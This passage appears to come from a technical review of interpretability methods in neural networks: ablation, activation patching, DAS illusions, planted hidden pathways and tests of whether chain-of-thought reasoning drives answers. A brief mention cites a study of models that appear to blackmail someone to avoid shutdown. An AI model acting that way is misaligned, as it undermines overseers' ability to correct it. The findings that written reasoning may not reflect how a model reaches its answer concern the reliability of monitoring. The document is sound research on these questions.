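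Mueller recommends putting new content into a component as well as removing it, and testing methods on small models with redundancy built in. The experiments on dual-route models do both. It is less clear how often such redundancy occurs in large language models. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in one, and that causes in neural networks often add up, in which case removing any one has a measurable effect.

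### What an ablation measures

Ablation and transplant can give conflicting results even when nothing in the network compensates for a missing part. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) gives a construction with just two components. Suppose a network answers "yes" if the sum of their contributions is above zero. On the recipient input, each contributes −0.5, so the total is −1 and the answer is "no". On the donor input, each contributes +1.

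Patching either component from the donor gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which changes the answer to "yes". Removing either component gives −0.5, and the answer is still "no". If a component contributes a_recipient on one input and a_donor on the other, then

change from patching = a_donor − a_recipient

change from ablation = −a_recipient

Khemais proves that neither quantity bounds the other. In this example, each component looks decisive under patching but dispensable under ablation.

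A small loss after an ablation therefore supports only the conclusion that the model can manage without the component when everything else is in place. It doesn't show that the component is idle in a normal run, since the dual-route models use the channel even though they can do without it.

The measured loss also depends on the kind of ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats replacing a component's output with zero, an average or content from another input as different doses of the same intervention. In the dual-route models, setting the channel to zero reduced the number of correct answers by 22 and 6, while filling it with broadcasts from an unrelated input reduced it by 96 and 84. The channel was empty in half of the training examples, and the models had learned to work without it. A broadcast from another input looks normal but contains the wrong name. This misleading content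 probably causes part of the larger loss, so that loss isn't a cleaner measure of how much the models need the channel.

The transplant is also a limited measure because it creates a conflict that doesn't arise in ordinary runs, with the channel pointing to Bill while the second route still points to Jeff. The 76 and 134 hybrid answers show that the location module uses the channel, but not how much weight it gives the channel when the two routes agree. The remaining answers don't show that the model didn't use the channel in those cases, because the second route may have outweighed it.

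### From known channels to pretrained models

He and Wu also tried their test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. The model first answers a question about who owns something by writing a name. A new message then lists names with locker codes and asks for the code for the name in the previous answer. He and Wu replaced the internal state at the written name with the state from a donor in which somebody else is the owner.

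The transplant raised the number of hybrid answers, which combine the donor's owner with the recipient's list of codes, from 12 to 71 of 128. The donor's own code appeared 11 times, up from 5. The transplant changed 72 outputs. In 70 of these cases, restoring the original attention weights the model uses to read the list undid the change, and installing only the new weights reproduced it. Random weight changes of matched size did both in only 2 cases.

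This is good evidence that the test can work in an ordinary transformer, but the setting was favourable because the model wrote the intermediate name into the text, so He and Wu knew where to find the message. That message still wasn't the only route to the answer. When they replaced what later tokens read at the name with an average, the model still got 69 of 128 answers right, down from 100.

In most large models, researchers don't know which state carries a message or which components read it. Small networks with known routes show that accuracy and ablation can fail to distinguish relay from recombination, and that training can produce either. These small networks can't show how often large models use each one.

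The result in a large model also depends on which layer researchers patch. *Look Before You Leap* patched the last token of a question about one story (the donor) into a question about another (the recipient). In Pythia (2.8B), patches before layer 13 left the recipient's answer unchanged. Patches at layers 15 and 16 made the model answer the donor's question about the recipient's story, with its usual accuracy. Patches after layer 27 mostly produced the donor's answer. These outcomes correspond to ignoring, recombining and relaying, and all three occurred in one model doing one task. By the late layers the model has already found the donor's answer, so relaying it from there shows little about how the model found it.

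Patching can give interpretable results in only a narrow range of layers. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) gave models a passage and a table that assigns a symbol to each of several languages, and asked for the symbol of the passage's language. The patch came from a donor prompt with a passage in another language and a different table. The hybrid answer was the symbol that the recipient prompt's table assigns to the language of the donor passage. In Qwen 3.6 (27B), which has 64 layers, patches up to layer 33 did not produce this answer. Mazaheri considers the results interpretable only from layer 36 to layer 42, because deeper patches increasingly replaced the rest of the computation. In Gemma 4 (31B), only one of the tested layers gave an interpretable result. In Llama 3.1 (8B) none did, perhaps because that model answered only 61 percent of the questions correctly before patching.

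Early patches may fail because the model gets the original information by another route. When Mazaheri patched a language into Qwen at layer 33, it was no longer present in the later layers. The patch covered only the last few tokens, so the original passage was still available, and the model may have picked up its language again from there. Blocking access to the passage after the patch would test this explanation, but Mazaheri did not run that experiment.

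## Routes that become active only when researchers intervene

He and Wu's dual-route models used both of their routes in ordinary runs. In other networks, an intervention activates a route that did little or nothing before, much as editing a model's written reasoning can change how it reaches an answer. A newly activated route can make a component look unimportant by taking over when researchers remove that component. It can also make a false hypothesis look true, because a patch may produce the predicted answer through a pathway that ordinary inputs never use.

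### Heads that take over from others

The best-known example of a takeover is in how a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The expected next word is "Mary", the indirect object. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, completes such sentences. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass on a signal about which name position to avoid. Three "name mover" heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the last token position.

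When Wang and colleagues removed these three primary heads, the model still preferred "Mary" because other heads began to copy the name. They identified eight of these backup heads. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described the same kind of self-repair and called it the "Hydra effect".

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how the work shifts between heads. A head's direct contribution to the logit difference is how much its output favours "Mary" over "John".

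| Source | Ordinary run | Primary heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | +2.519 | 0 |
| 8 backup heads | +0.567 | +1.680 |
| 133 other heads | −0.773 | +0.392 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.574 | 2.290 |

The heads' contributions don't add up to the total because other components, such as the MLPs, also contribute. In an ordinary run, the primary heads contribute almost as much as the whole logit difference, but removing them lowers the difference by only 0.28, or 11 percent.

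The backup heads restore 1.11 of the lost 2.52. The 133 other heads restore slightly more, 1.17, because their combined effect changes from against "Mary" to in favour of it. So the backup heads account for only about half of the direct compensation. Some of the rest may come from heads that normally suppress a copied name and have less to suppress when the copying stops.

To test whether the backup heads' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the primary heads and held the backup heads at their outputs from an ordinary run. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. When the researchers instead reduced the primary heads' output in steps of a quarter, the size of the backup heads' output rose at each step, by 15 percent in total. The backup heads therefore contribute a little even in ordinary runs, and more as the primary heads contribute less.

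### Why removing one part at a time understates its role

Gong and colleagues compared the effect of removing heads one at a time with the effect of removing them together.

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate drops in logit difference | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the backup heads lowers the logit difference by 0.30 while the primary heads are intact, but by 1.02 once the primary heads have been removed. Ablating only one group therefore understates its importance, because the backup heads compensate when the primary heads are removed and contribute little while the primary heads are intact. Even with all eleven heads removed, about half of the logit difference remains, so these heads aren't the whole mechanism.

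A simplified version of an example from the paper shows how complete the concealment can be. Let q be 1 while a primary component works and 0 when it is gone, let b be the same for its backup, and let the score of the right answer be

score = q + (1 − q) · b

The score is 1 with both q and b in place, stays at 1 if either is removed, and falls to 0 if both are removed. While q is 1, b has no effect on the score, so the gradient with respect to b is also zero. Ablating b or taking its gradient in the intact network therefore cannot distinguish this backup from a component that does nothing.

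Gong and colleagues therefore measure each candidate head twice, with the primary heads present and with them removed. Let z be the model's logits in an ordinary run, z_u the logits without head u, z_S the logits without the primary heads, and z_S,u the logits without either. The head's score is

growth(u) = D(z_S − z_S,u) − D(z − z_u)

D measures the size of a change v in the logits as

D(v) = average over prompts of Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

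where pᵢ is the ordinary probability of token i and v̄ is the average of v weighted by those probabilities. Changes to likely words count for more, and adding the same amount to every logit counts for nothing. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, and a head that matters more once the primary heads are gone scores above zero.

Researchers often evaluate such a ranking by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, here a backup head, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, a random one has 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank negative cases above positive ones. The growth score had an AUROC of 0.941 for finding the eight backup heads among 141 candidates, compared with 0.603 for ordinary single ablation. A high AUROC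 still allows errors at the top of the list when positive cases are this rare, and only four of the eight highest-scoring heads were known backups.

The result depends on which heads the researchers remove first. When they instead removed sets of three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40. So the score isn't just a measure of which heads matter in any damaged model. But a researcher has to know the primary heads before using the method.

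Researchers can also find the backup heads with some measurements on the intact model. Ranking heads by how closely their activity varies with that of the primary heads gives an AUROC of 0.93, and ranking them by attention from the last token to "Mary" gives 0.96. The equation above implies that a perfectly idle backup can't be found from its own ablation effect or gradient, but real backups can still be detected from their activity and attention.

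Evidence from other settings is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested four groups of heads in GPT-2 small and compared each candidate head's growth score with how much repair was lost when they froze that head. The average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the heads with the highest growth scores, along with the primary heads, always did more damage than removing random ones. Averaged over model families, it did 6.7 times as much damage, but choosing heads with an existing gradient method did 6.9 times as much.

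### A patch that works through two inactive directions

With backup heads, the danger is that researchers overlook a component that matters. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, described the opposite danger: a patch can appear to locate a variable in a place the model doesn't use. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden values:

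h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The network copies x through h₃. The value h₁ also equals x but has no effect on the output, so its direction is called disconnected. The value h₂ would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero, so its direction is called dormant.

Suppose the recipient input is 1 and the donor input is 5. Patching h₁ alone does not change the output, which does not depend on h₁, and neither does patching h₂ alone, because h₂ is zero in both runs. The recipient's state is (1, 0, 1) and the donor's is (5, 0, 5), so they differ along the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally, but only because of h₁. Patching this direction changes both coordinates and moves the recipient to (3, 2, 1). The patch leaves h₃ at 1, but the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, which is the donor's answer.

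A search such as DAS could find this mixture, and transformers have many disconnected dimensions that could form part of it. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden values and compresses them into 768 numbers before adding them to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden values are disconnected.

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a case in the task with Mary and John. The recipient and donor differed in which name came first, and they used DAS to search for a single direction that carries this information. They ran the search both in an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for the task and in the residual stream just after it. A successful patch would make the model assign "John" a higher probability than "Mary".

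| What they patched | Share of the logit difference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

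Patching all the MLP's hidden values slightly helped the right answer, but patching one direction among them removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the direction's disconnected part was removed, even though that part had no effect by itself. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same removal. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction in the MLP is an illusion and the one in the residual stream is real. They expect such illusions in many MLPs between two components that pass information to each other.

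### Whether such a direction is an illusion

Some of the researchers who developed DAS disagree. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such directions will be common but see them as facts about how networks represent information. They mainly object that the test for illusions can also reject a real direction. In the three-value network, the h₃ direction has a disconnected part, because lowering h₂ by 0.4 and raising h₃ by 0.8 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patched along this remainder, the output was only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would also count the h₃ direction as an illusion.

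That figure depends on whether the remainder is rescaled, because the formula for patching along a direction requires a vector of length one and the remainder is shorter. After rescaling, the patched state is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5 again, so h₃ passes the test. The mixture of h₁ and h₂ also passes, because its remainder points in the same direction. The test therefore cannot distinguish the real direction from the supposed illusion in this small network. Makelov and colleagues say that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden values swaps the roles of the two directions. They argue that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's hidden values with the residual stream.

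Wu and colleagues also doubt that the search in the MLP found any structure, because its patch changed only 4.2 percent of the answers. They point out that a patch can remove a large share of the logit difference without changing the model's behaviour. For example, a patch that reduces the probability of "Mary" from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference. In the experiment, however, the average logit difference was about 3.5, so removing 46.7 percent of it is a substantial shift. Makelov and colleagues argue that three components with such an effect would be enough to change the answer.

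The criticism is stronger on a second task. Makelov and colleagues had trained DAS on single pairs of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks, and found directions that changed one answer to the other. Wu and colleagues reply that a search trained on one pair only needs to find some direction that brings in the donor's answer, which reveals little about how the model recalls facts in general. They recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

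Both sides agree that the patched direction can change the output, but they disagree about what follows from that. The patch supports the claim that researchers can control the answer from this location, though the whole-MLP result is strong evidence against the claim that the model uses this direction to track the order of the names.

### Harmless and misleading departures from natural states

Patching often produces internal states that no ordinary input would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric reason. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius r around the origin, and two of them are (r, 0) and (0, r). A patch that takes the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) produces (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the circle. They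 also found that three common methods, including DAS, produce such divergent states in language models.

Some departures are harmless. If the patched state differs from natural ones only in ways that later layers ignore, the rest of the computation proceeds as usual. Others activate hidden pathways, parts of the network that are silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues build a small network that sorts states into classes A and B using three units:

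unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs class A if the sum of its units' activations is above zero. The natural states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates unit 1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates unit 2. The natural states for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no units. Unit 3 is inactive in all four states.

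A researcher who wants to turn B into A might steer by adding the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now outputs A. But units 1 and 2 are still at zero, and the whole score of 0.5 comes from unit 3, which no natural A state activates. The second B state also becomes an A, through unit 1. Both changes produce the same answer, but only the second uses a unit that the network uses for class A in ordinary runs.

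A hidden pathway's effects may also appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of this network, the first patched state leads to class A in some contexts, but in others it leads to a third class that natural states would not produce there. So a patch that gives the right answer on every test prompt could still behave differently in other contexts.

Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS to reduce such departures. The penalty pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the same values for the hypothesis's variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. But a state can be close to natural ones and still activate a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues had no general method for identifying harmful departures, and they stress that whether a departure is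 harmful depends on what the researcher claims.

### Planting pathways that researchers can switch off

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches work through a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore added such pathways themselves to four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The researchers used two tasks. In the gender task, the model should continue a prompt such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he", and one about a queen with "she". In the agreement task, it should continue "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". An intervention changes the residual stream at one token so that the model gives the answer for the other gender or number.

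A planted unit reads the input x to a later MLP and computes

a(x) = max(0, u · x − b)

where u is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold b higher than u · x ever gets on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts and leaves the model's answers unchanged. It becomes active only if an intervention pushes the state beyond its usual range along u. They planted 24 units at a time, in four variants:

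| Variant | Where the planted signal goes |
|---|---|
| Silent | New units that write directly to the output |
| Hijacked | One existing neuron with a strong influence on the answer |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each kept within its natural range |

The first three push at least some units outside their normal range. In the in-range variant, each neuron has a value it could have in an ordinary run, and only the combination is unusual.

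Across 928 configurations, Liu and Chen made 1,405,500 interventions, including full patches, added mean differences and several kinds of DAS. To find out which route an intervention used, they repeated it with the planted pathways switched off. If the intervention had first produced the intended answer but the answer changed back in the repeat, they counted the intervention as a wrong-mechanism success.

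### Why distance from natural states is a poor warning

Liu and Chen tested whether patches that succeed through a hidden pathway produce less natural states than patches that succeed through the model's own mechanism. They used two measures from earlier work, the distance to the nearest natural state and the distance from a local approximation of the natural states. On the gender task, the AUROC for distinguishing wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones was between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, which is worse than chance. The patches that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine successes. On the agreement task, the AUROC never exceeded 0.62.

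Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can flip the decision after a small change to the state, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. A third measure, Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much natural states vary in each direction. It did better in some cases, with an AUROC of up to 0.73 on the gender task, but fell as low as 0.32 in others.

Nearest-neighbour distance can help somewhat when failed interventions are included. When Liu and Chen used it to look for all interventions, failed or successful, in which planted pathways supplied more than half of the decision margin, its AUROC on the gender task was between 0.53 and 0.80. But researchers usually base their claims on successful interventions, and the measure failed on those.

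### Testing what a decision depends on

Instead of measuring how unusual the patched state is, Liu and Chen's own test checks whether the answer depends on unusual activity in later layers. They call it Hidden-Pathway Contribution, or HPC. They first record the range of each MLP neuron at the last token in natural runs, separately for each answer. After a patch, they note which answer the model gives. They then run the patched model again, this time forcing each later neuron to stay within its range for that answer, and compare the results:

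HPC = max(0, sign(LD) · (LD − LD_clamped)) / median |LD_natural|

LD is the logit difference between the two answers after the patch, and LD_clamped is the same difference with the neurons held in range. Dividing by the typical size of the difference in natural runs puts the result on a common scale. Suppose a patch gives "she" a lead of 4 over "he", clamping reduces the lead to 1, and the typical natural lead is 3. HPC is then (4 − 1)/3 = 1, which means the unusual activity contributed as much as the entire lead in a typical natural run. HPC is zero if a departure from natural states has no effect on later layers.

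For the silent, hijacked and distributed pathways, HPC identified wrong-mechanism successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 in all four models. These scores are partly a result of how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success. The natural range of a silent planted unit is exactly zero, so clamping switches it off, which is close to their definition. They treat these three variants as a basic check.

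The in-range pathways are the harder test because clamping changes little when every neuron is already within its range. In the three larger models, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. In GPT-2 small, it was 0.94 on the agreement task but only 0.54 on the gender task.

A modified test compares combinations of values. Before clamping, it replaces each layer's activity with the closest match that can be built from the patterns of variation among 30 similar natural runs. This raised the AUROC for in-range pathways to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task. On the gender task, the AUROC was still only 0.57 in GPT-2 small and 0.48 in Qwen, where no other detector was reliable either. A pathway that uses ordinary values in an unusual combination can therefore go undetected by every test Liu and Chen tried.

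### How often DAS finds the planted route

The DAS training objective doesn't distinguish between routes to the predicted answer. Liu and Chen trained it on models with planted pathways. For the three easily detectable variants, the table gives the share of successful patches in which these pathways supplied more than half of the decision margin.

| Model | Gender task | Agreement task |
|---|---|---|
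| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

On the gender task, DAS nearly always found the planted route. High interchange accuracy in these models would be almost no evidence of how they choose a pronoun in ordinary runs. GPT-2 small largely didn't have this problem on the agreement task, where Liu and Chen say the natural signal is strong. DAS used in-range pathways less often, in 6 to 38 percent of its successes.

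A patch can also activate a hidden route by pushing a state further than natural inputs do. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the unmodified models, so the search could not have learned to use the planted pathways. They then applied the resulting directions to the models with the pathways in place, at up to four times the normal strength. For the detectable variants on the gender task, the pathways still dominated 31 to 63 percent of the successes in the three larger models.

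In another experiment, Liu and Chen barred DAS from the 32 directions along which natural states vary most, and from the direction it had found in the unmodified model. If the model's own signal lies in those directions, any remaining success must come from elsewhere. In GPT-2 small with the detectable pathways, the restricted search still succeeded on 12 to 26 percent of gender examples, and every success came mainly from the planted pathways. On the agreement task in the Pythia models, it succeeded on 16 to 24 percent of examples, but only 20 to 51 percent of those successes came mainly from planted pathways, probably because the models' own signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

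Liu and Chen tested a penalty on unusual activity in later layers, but only on GPT-2 small. On the gender task, it cut the share of ordinary DAS's successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from at least 98.5 percent to less than 5 percent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. The penalty didn't solve this problem for the restricted search, which succeeded less often but still relied on planted pathways in at least 92 percent of its successes.

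### What happens in unmodified models

The planted pathways show what can go wrong, but not how often. To estimate that, Liu and Chen ran the same kinds of intervention on the four models without planted pathways and counted the successes with an HPC above 1. For full patches, mean differences and ordinary DAS, these made up at most 0.8 percent of successes for every model and task, and zero percent in Qwen.

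Restricted DAS gave mixed results. In Pythia-6.9B, when researchers excluded only the main direction of variation and the original DAS direction, the search succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of these successes had an HPC above 1. This fits the view of Wu and colleagues that a model's signal can extend over many directions, so a search may still find part of it after researchers exclude the most obvious directions.

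In Qwen, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task and 10 of 71 on the gender task had an HPC above 1 with the same directions excluded. All of these came from patches at the last token, where full patches and mean differences produced no such cases. The patches worked by pushing normally active neurons beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates for wrong-mechanism successes because an unmodified model has no planted pathway that they could switch off to confirm the route. Clamping might also exaggerate the dependence if later layers respond to it.

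The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about pathways that HPC can detect. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways, it flagged 80 to 94 percent of the wrong-mechanism successes that used detectable pathways, but at most 2.6 percent of those that used in-range ones. The results also don't settle the dispute over MLP directions, because Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected fewer illusions. HPC clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it could also miss a route that runs through attention heads, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

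## Written reasoning steps and answers reached without them

Many models write out intermediate results, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model adding 111 and 435 may write that 111 + 400 = 511, then continue to 541 and 546. If it computes 541 from the written "511", the text is part of its route to the answer. But the model can still read the question, so it might work out the total directly and write the steps only because it was trained to show them. Both routes can produce the same text and answer.

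*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) sorts these possibilities by causal structure. In a causal chain, the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning determines the answer. With a common cause, the question determines both, and the reasoning has no effect on the answer. With full connection, the answer depends on both the question and the reasoning. A significant share of the model and task pairs in the experiments had one of the last two structures.

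The usual test is to put an error into the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Gao (2023), in *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, did this with solutions to school maths problems, changing one number by at most 3. Some GPT models still reached the right answer, so their answers can't have depended on that written number alone. But the error may have made the models stop relying on the text. If so, the test is weak evidence of how they use written steps when nobody alters them.

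### Changing one digit in a sum

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, looked for such a side effect in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They had it add three-digit numbers, a task it may be able to do without written steps. They built 256 chains of thought in one fixed format, based on what the model usually writes, so only the numbers differed.

| Step | Text |
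|---|---|
| Breakdown | 111 + 435 = 111 + 400 + 30 + 5 |
| First sum | 111 + 400 = 511 |
| Second sum | 511 + 30 = 541 |
| Third sum | 541 + 5 = 546 |
| First copy of the total | So the sum is 546 |
| Second copy of the total | output only "546" |

The first experiment changed a number that a step depends on and checked the model's next number. If "511 + 30" becomes "611 + 30", a model that uses the written number should continue with 641. The next number followed the change 39.3 percent of the time on average over the five steps after the breakdown, but only 21.1 percent of the time for the second sum. Even at the first copy of the total, where the model only has to repeat the number just written, it repeated the changed number about half the time and otherwise gave the original total.

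Kang and colleagues conclude that in at least half of these cases the model had already determined its answer independently of the text. That doesn't follow, because "541 + 5" was left unchanged in the text, and the model could have calculated the total from it.

Further tests in an appendix show how much depends on other copies of a number. In the example, "511" appears twice, as the result of the first sum and at the start of the second.

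| What they changed | Second sum follows the change |
|---|---|
| Only the first "511" | 9.4% |
| Only the second "511" | 21.1% |
| The second "511" and both earlier mentions of "111 + 400" | 58.8% |
| Both copies of "511" | 100% |

When both copies read 611, the model always continued with 641, although "111 + 400 = 611" is false and the question still leads to 541. Similarly, the model's final answer to the user never followed a change to the last copy of the total alone, but followed 99.2 percent of the time when both copies changed. The two copies back each other up, so editing only one hides how much the model relies on them.

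### How the model continues after an error

In the second experiment, Kang and colleagues introduced errors at 12 positions in each of the 256 chains and let the model continue freely after each error, which gave 3,072 continuations. Two of the researchers labelled 60 continuations by hand, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full set.

| Category | What the model does | By hand | By Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
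| Correction | Points out the error and fixes it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through | Carries the error into a wrong final answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery | Adds an unusual step that leads back to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override | Reasons with the error, then gives the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The 60 hand-labelled continuations come from only five sums, which may explain some of the difference between the columns.

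Correction is the most common category and the hardest to interpret. After an inserted "112 + 100 = 812", the model may write "Wait" and give 212. Two different processes could produce this text. The model may have checked the step and found the error, in which case the written steps matter to its calculation. Or it may already have computed the final total and found that 812 didn't lead to it.

Kang and colleagues count recovery as justification, meaning that the model changes its later steps to fit an answer it already has. In their example, the sum 252 + 175, they inserted "500" where the model should have added 100, and it continued with "− 325". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 500 − 325 = 175, so the repair requires only the second number from the question, not the total. Override is clearer evidence that the model had the answer from another source. In one case, the faulty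 steps for 148 + 753 led to 601, but the model gave the correct sum, 901, so something other than those steps must have supplied it.

These categories also undermine a popular measure that Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023, which counts how often the final answer stays the same despite an error in the reasoning. Correcting the error and following it through both suggest that the model uses its written steps, but the answer stays the same only when the model corrects the error.

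### Patching by layer and freezing attention

Kang and colleagues took the corrections as a sign that the model might use its written steps in ordinary runs and rely on something else when it detects an error. They tested this in detail on the second sum.

In the third experiment, they altered the internal state at "511" instead of the text. They took the state from a run on a different sum and patched it in one layer at a time. Patches in layers 5 to 19 mostly changed the next number as predicted, while earlier and later patches mostly left it unchanged. They propose that the first few layers check the number against the rest of the text and mark it if it doesn't fit, so a patch after those layers brings in a number without the mark. By the last layers, on this account, the answer is already determined. Patching every layer up to a given depth gave nearly the same pattern, which suggests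 that any mark is in the state at the number's own position.

The fourth experiment tested whether the model changes which positions it attends to. Kang and colleagues recorded its attention weights on 20 other sums, then made it use those weights on the 256 chains with a changed number.

| Attention weights | Second sum follows the change |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 21.1% |
| From other sums with a changed number | 14.7% |
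| From other sums without changes | 73.3% |

The second row is a control, which shows that imposing weights from another sum doesn't by itself make the model follow the change. With weights from unaltered runs, the changed number usually determined the result, and no other number in the text could have led to 641. This is good evidence that the model normally computes the second sum largely from the written number, and that an ordinary text edit makes this reliance look much weaker than it is.

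### Does the model notice the change?

Kang and colleagues infer that the model detects the intervention and switches to another route. The apparent switch took only a single wrong digit, whereas the self-repair in GPT-2 small followed the removal of whole attention heads. But simpler explanations also fit the results.

The model may simply be resolving a contradiction. After the edit, the text reads "111 + 400 = 511, 611 + 30", where 511 and 611 should be the same number. When both copies were changed, removing the contradiction, the model followed the false number every time. So the model avoids an altered number only when it conflicts with a nearby copy, which is a sensible way to handle typing errors in ordinary text.

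The network may also run both routes at once instead of switching between them. In many edited runs, the original and the changed answer both had substantial probability. Kang and colleagues conclude that both mechanisms are usually active at once and that an intervention changes their relative weight, so the ordinary route still runs after an edit but has less influence. The attention results fit this account as well as they fit a complete change of route.

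The layer experiment has a different weakness, because its patches can't show whether the model adds to the patched number or just passes on the donor's next result. The donor sums differed from the recipients only in the hundreds digit of the second number. For 111 + 435, such a donor might be 111 + 535, which also adds 30 in the next step, giving 611 + 30 = 641. The model has already seen the 30 in the breakdown when it reaches "611", so the middle layers there may already contain 641. A donor such as 111 + 525 would distinguish the two explanations, because its own next result is 631, while adding the recipient's 30 to the patched 611 still gives 641.

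Kang and colleagues looked for an internal sign that the model had detected the edit, but the results were inconclusive. They took a "doubt" direction from earlier work, which makes reasoning models go back and revise more often, and subtracted it at layer 12. This raised the share of cases in which the second sum followed the changed number from 21.1 to 56.6 percent, while random directions had no meaningful effect. But the average difference between internal states with and without an edit was small and almost unrelated to the doubt direction. Subtracting that direction may make the model more likely to use any number, whether or not the edit had increased the doubt signal.

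The attention results also vary between steps. At the first copy of the total, imposing attention weights lowered the share of changed answers, whether the weights came from edited or unedited runs. Kang and colleagues suspect that weights from other sums damage the computation there. With two other prompts, and in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, most steps followed a change either nearly always or nearly never, and the DeepSeek model followed changes much more often. Kang and colleagues tested only addition, so it isn't known how common this side effect is in longer reasoning.

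Researchers can avoid inserting an error the model didn't write by having the model generate several alternatives itself. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resample a sentence and everything after it, then compare how the continuations end. They tested scenarios in which models appear to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Sentences about self-preservation looked like the reason for the decision but had unusually little effect on what followed. Since the model writes all the text, resampling shouldn't create the kind of contradiction that complicates edits.

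### An index of reliance on written reasoning

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, measure reliance on written reasoning by patching internal states. They prepare one prompt with reasoning and one without, both ending in a reference answer. They then replace the states at the reasoning tokens with the states at the same token positions in the prompt without reasoning. At each layer, they record how far the log-probability of the answer falls:

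Δ_reasoning = max(0, log P(answer) − log P(answer after the patch))

For comparison, they patch the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning, which gives Δ_control. The CoT Mediation Index is

CMI = max(0, Δ_reasoning − Δ_control) / (Δ_reasoning + Δ_control)

The index is set to zero if the two drops add up to less than 0.0001, and its denominator is always at least 0.001. If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and the control lowers it by 0.2, the index is (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. Because the index is a ratio, drops of 0.006 and 0.002 also give 0.5, so it can be high even when the effect on the answer is negligible.

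They averaged the index over layers for 20 yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA dataset. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Mean index | Share of layers above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.123 | 27.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.082 | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.056 | 8.2% |
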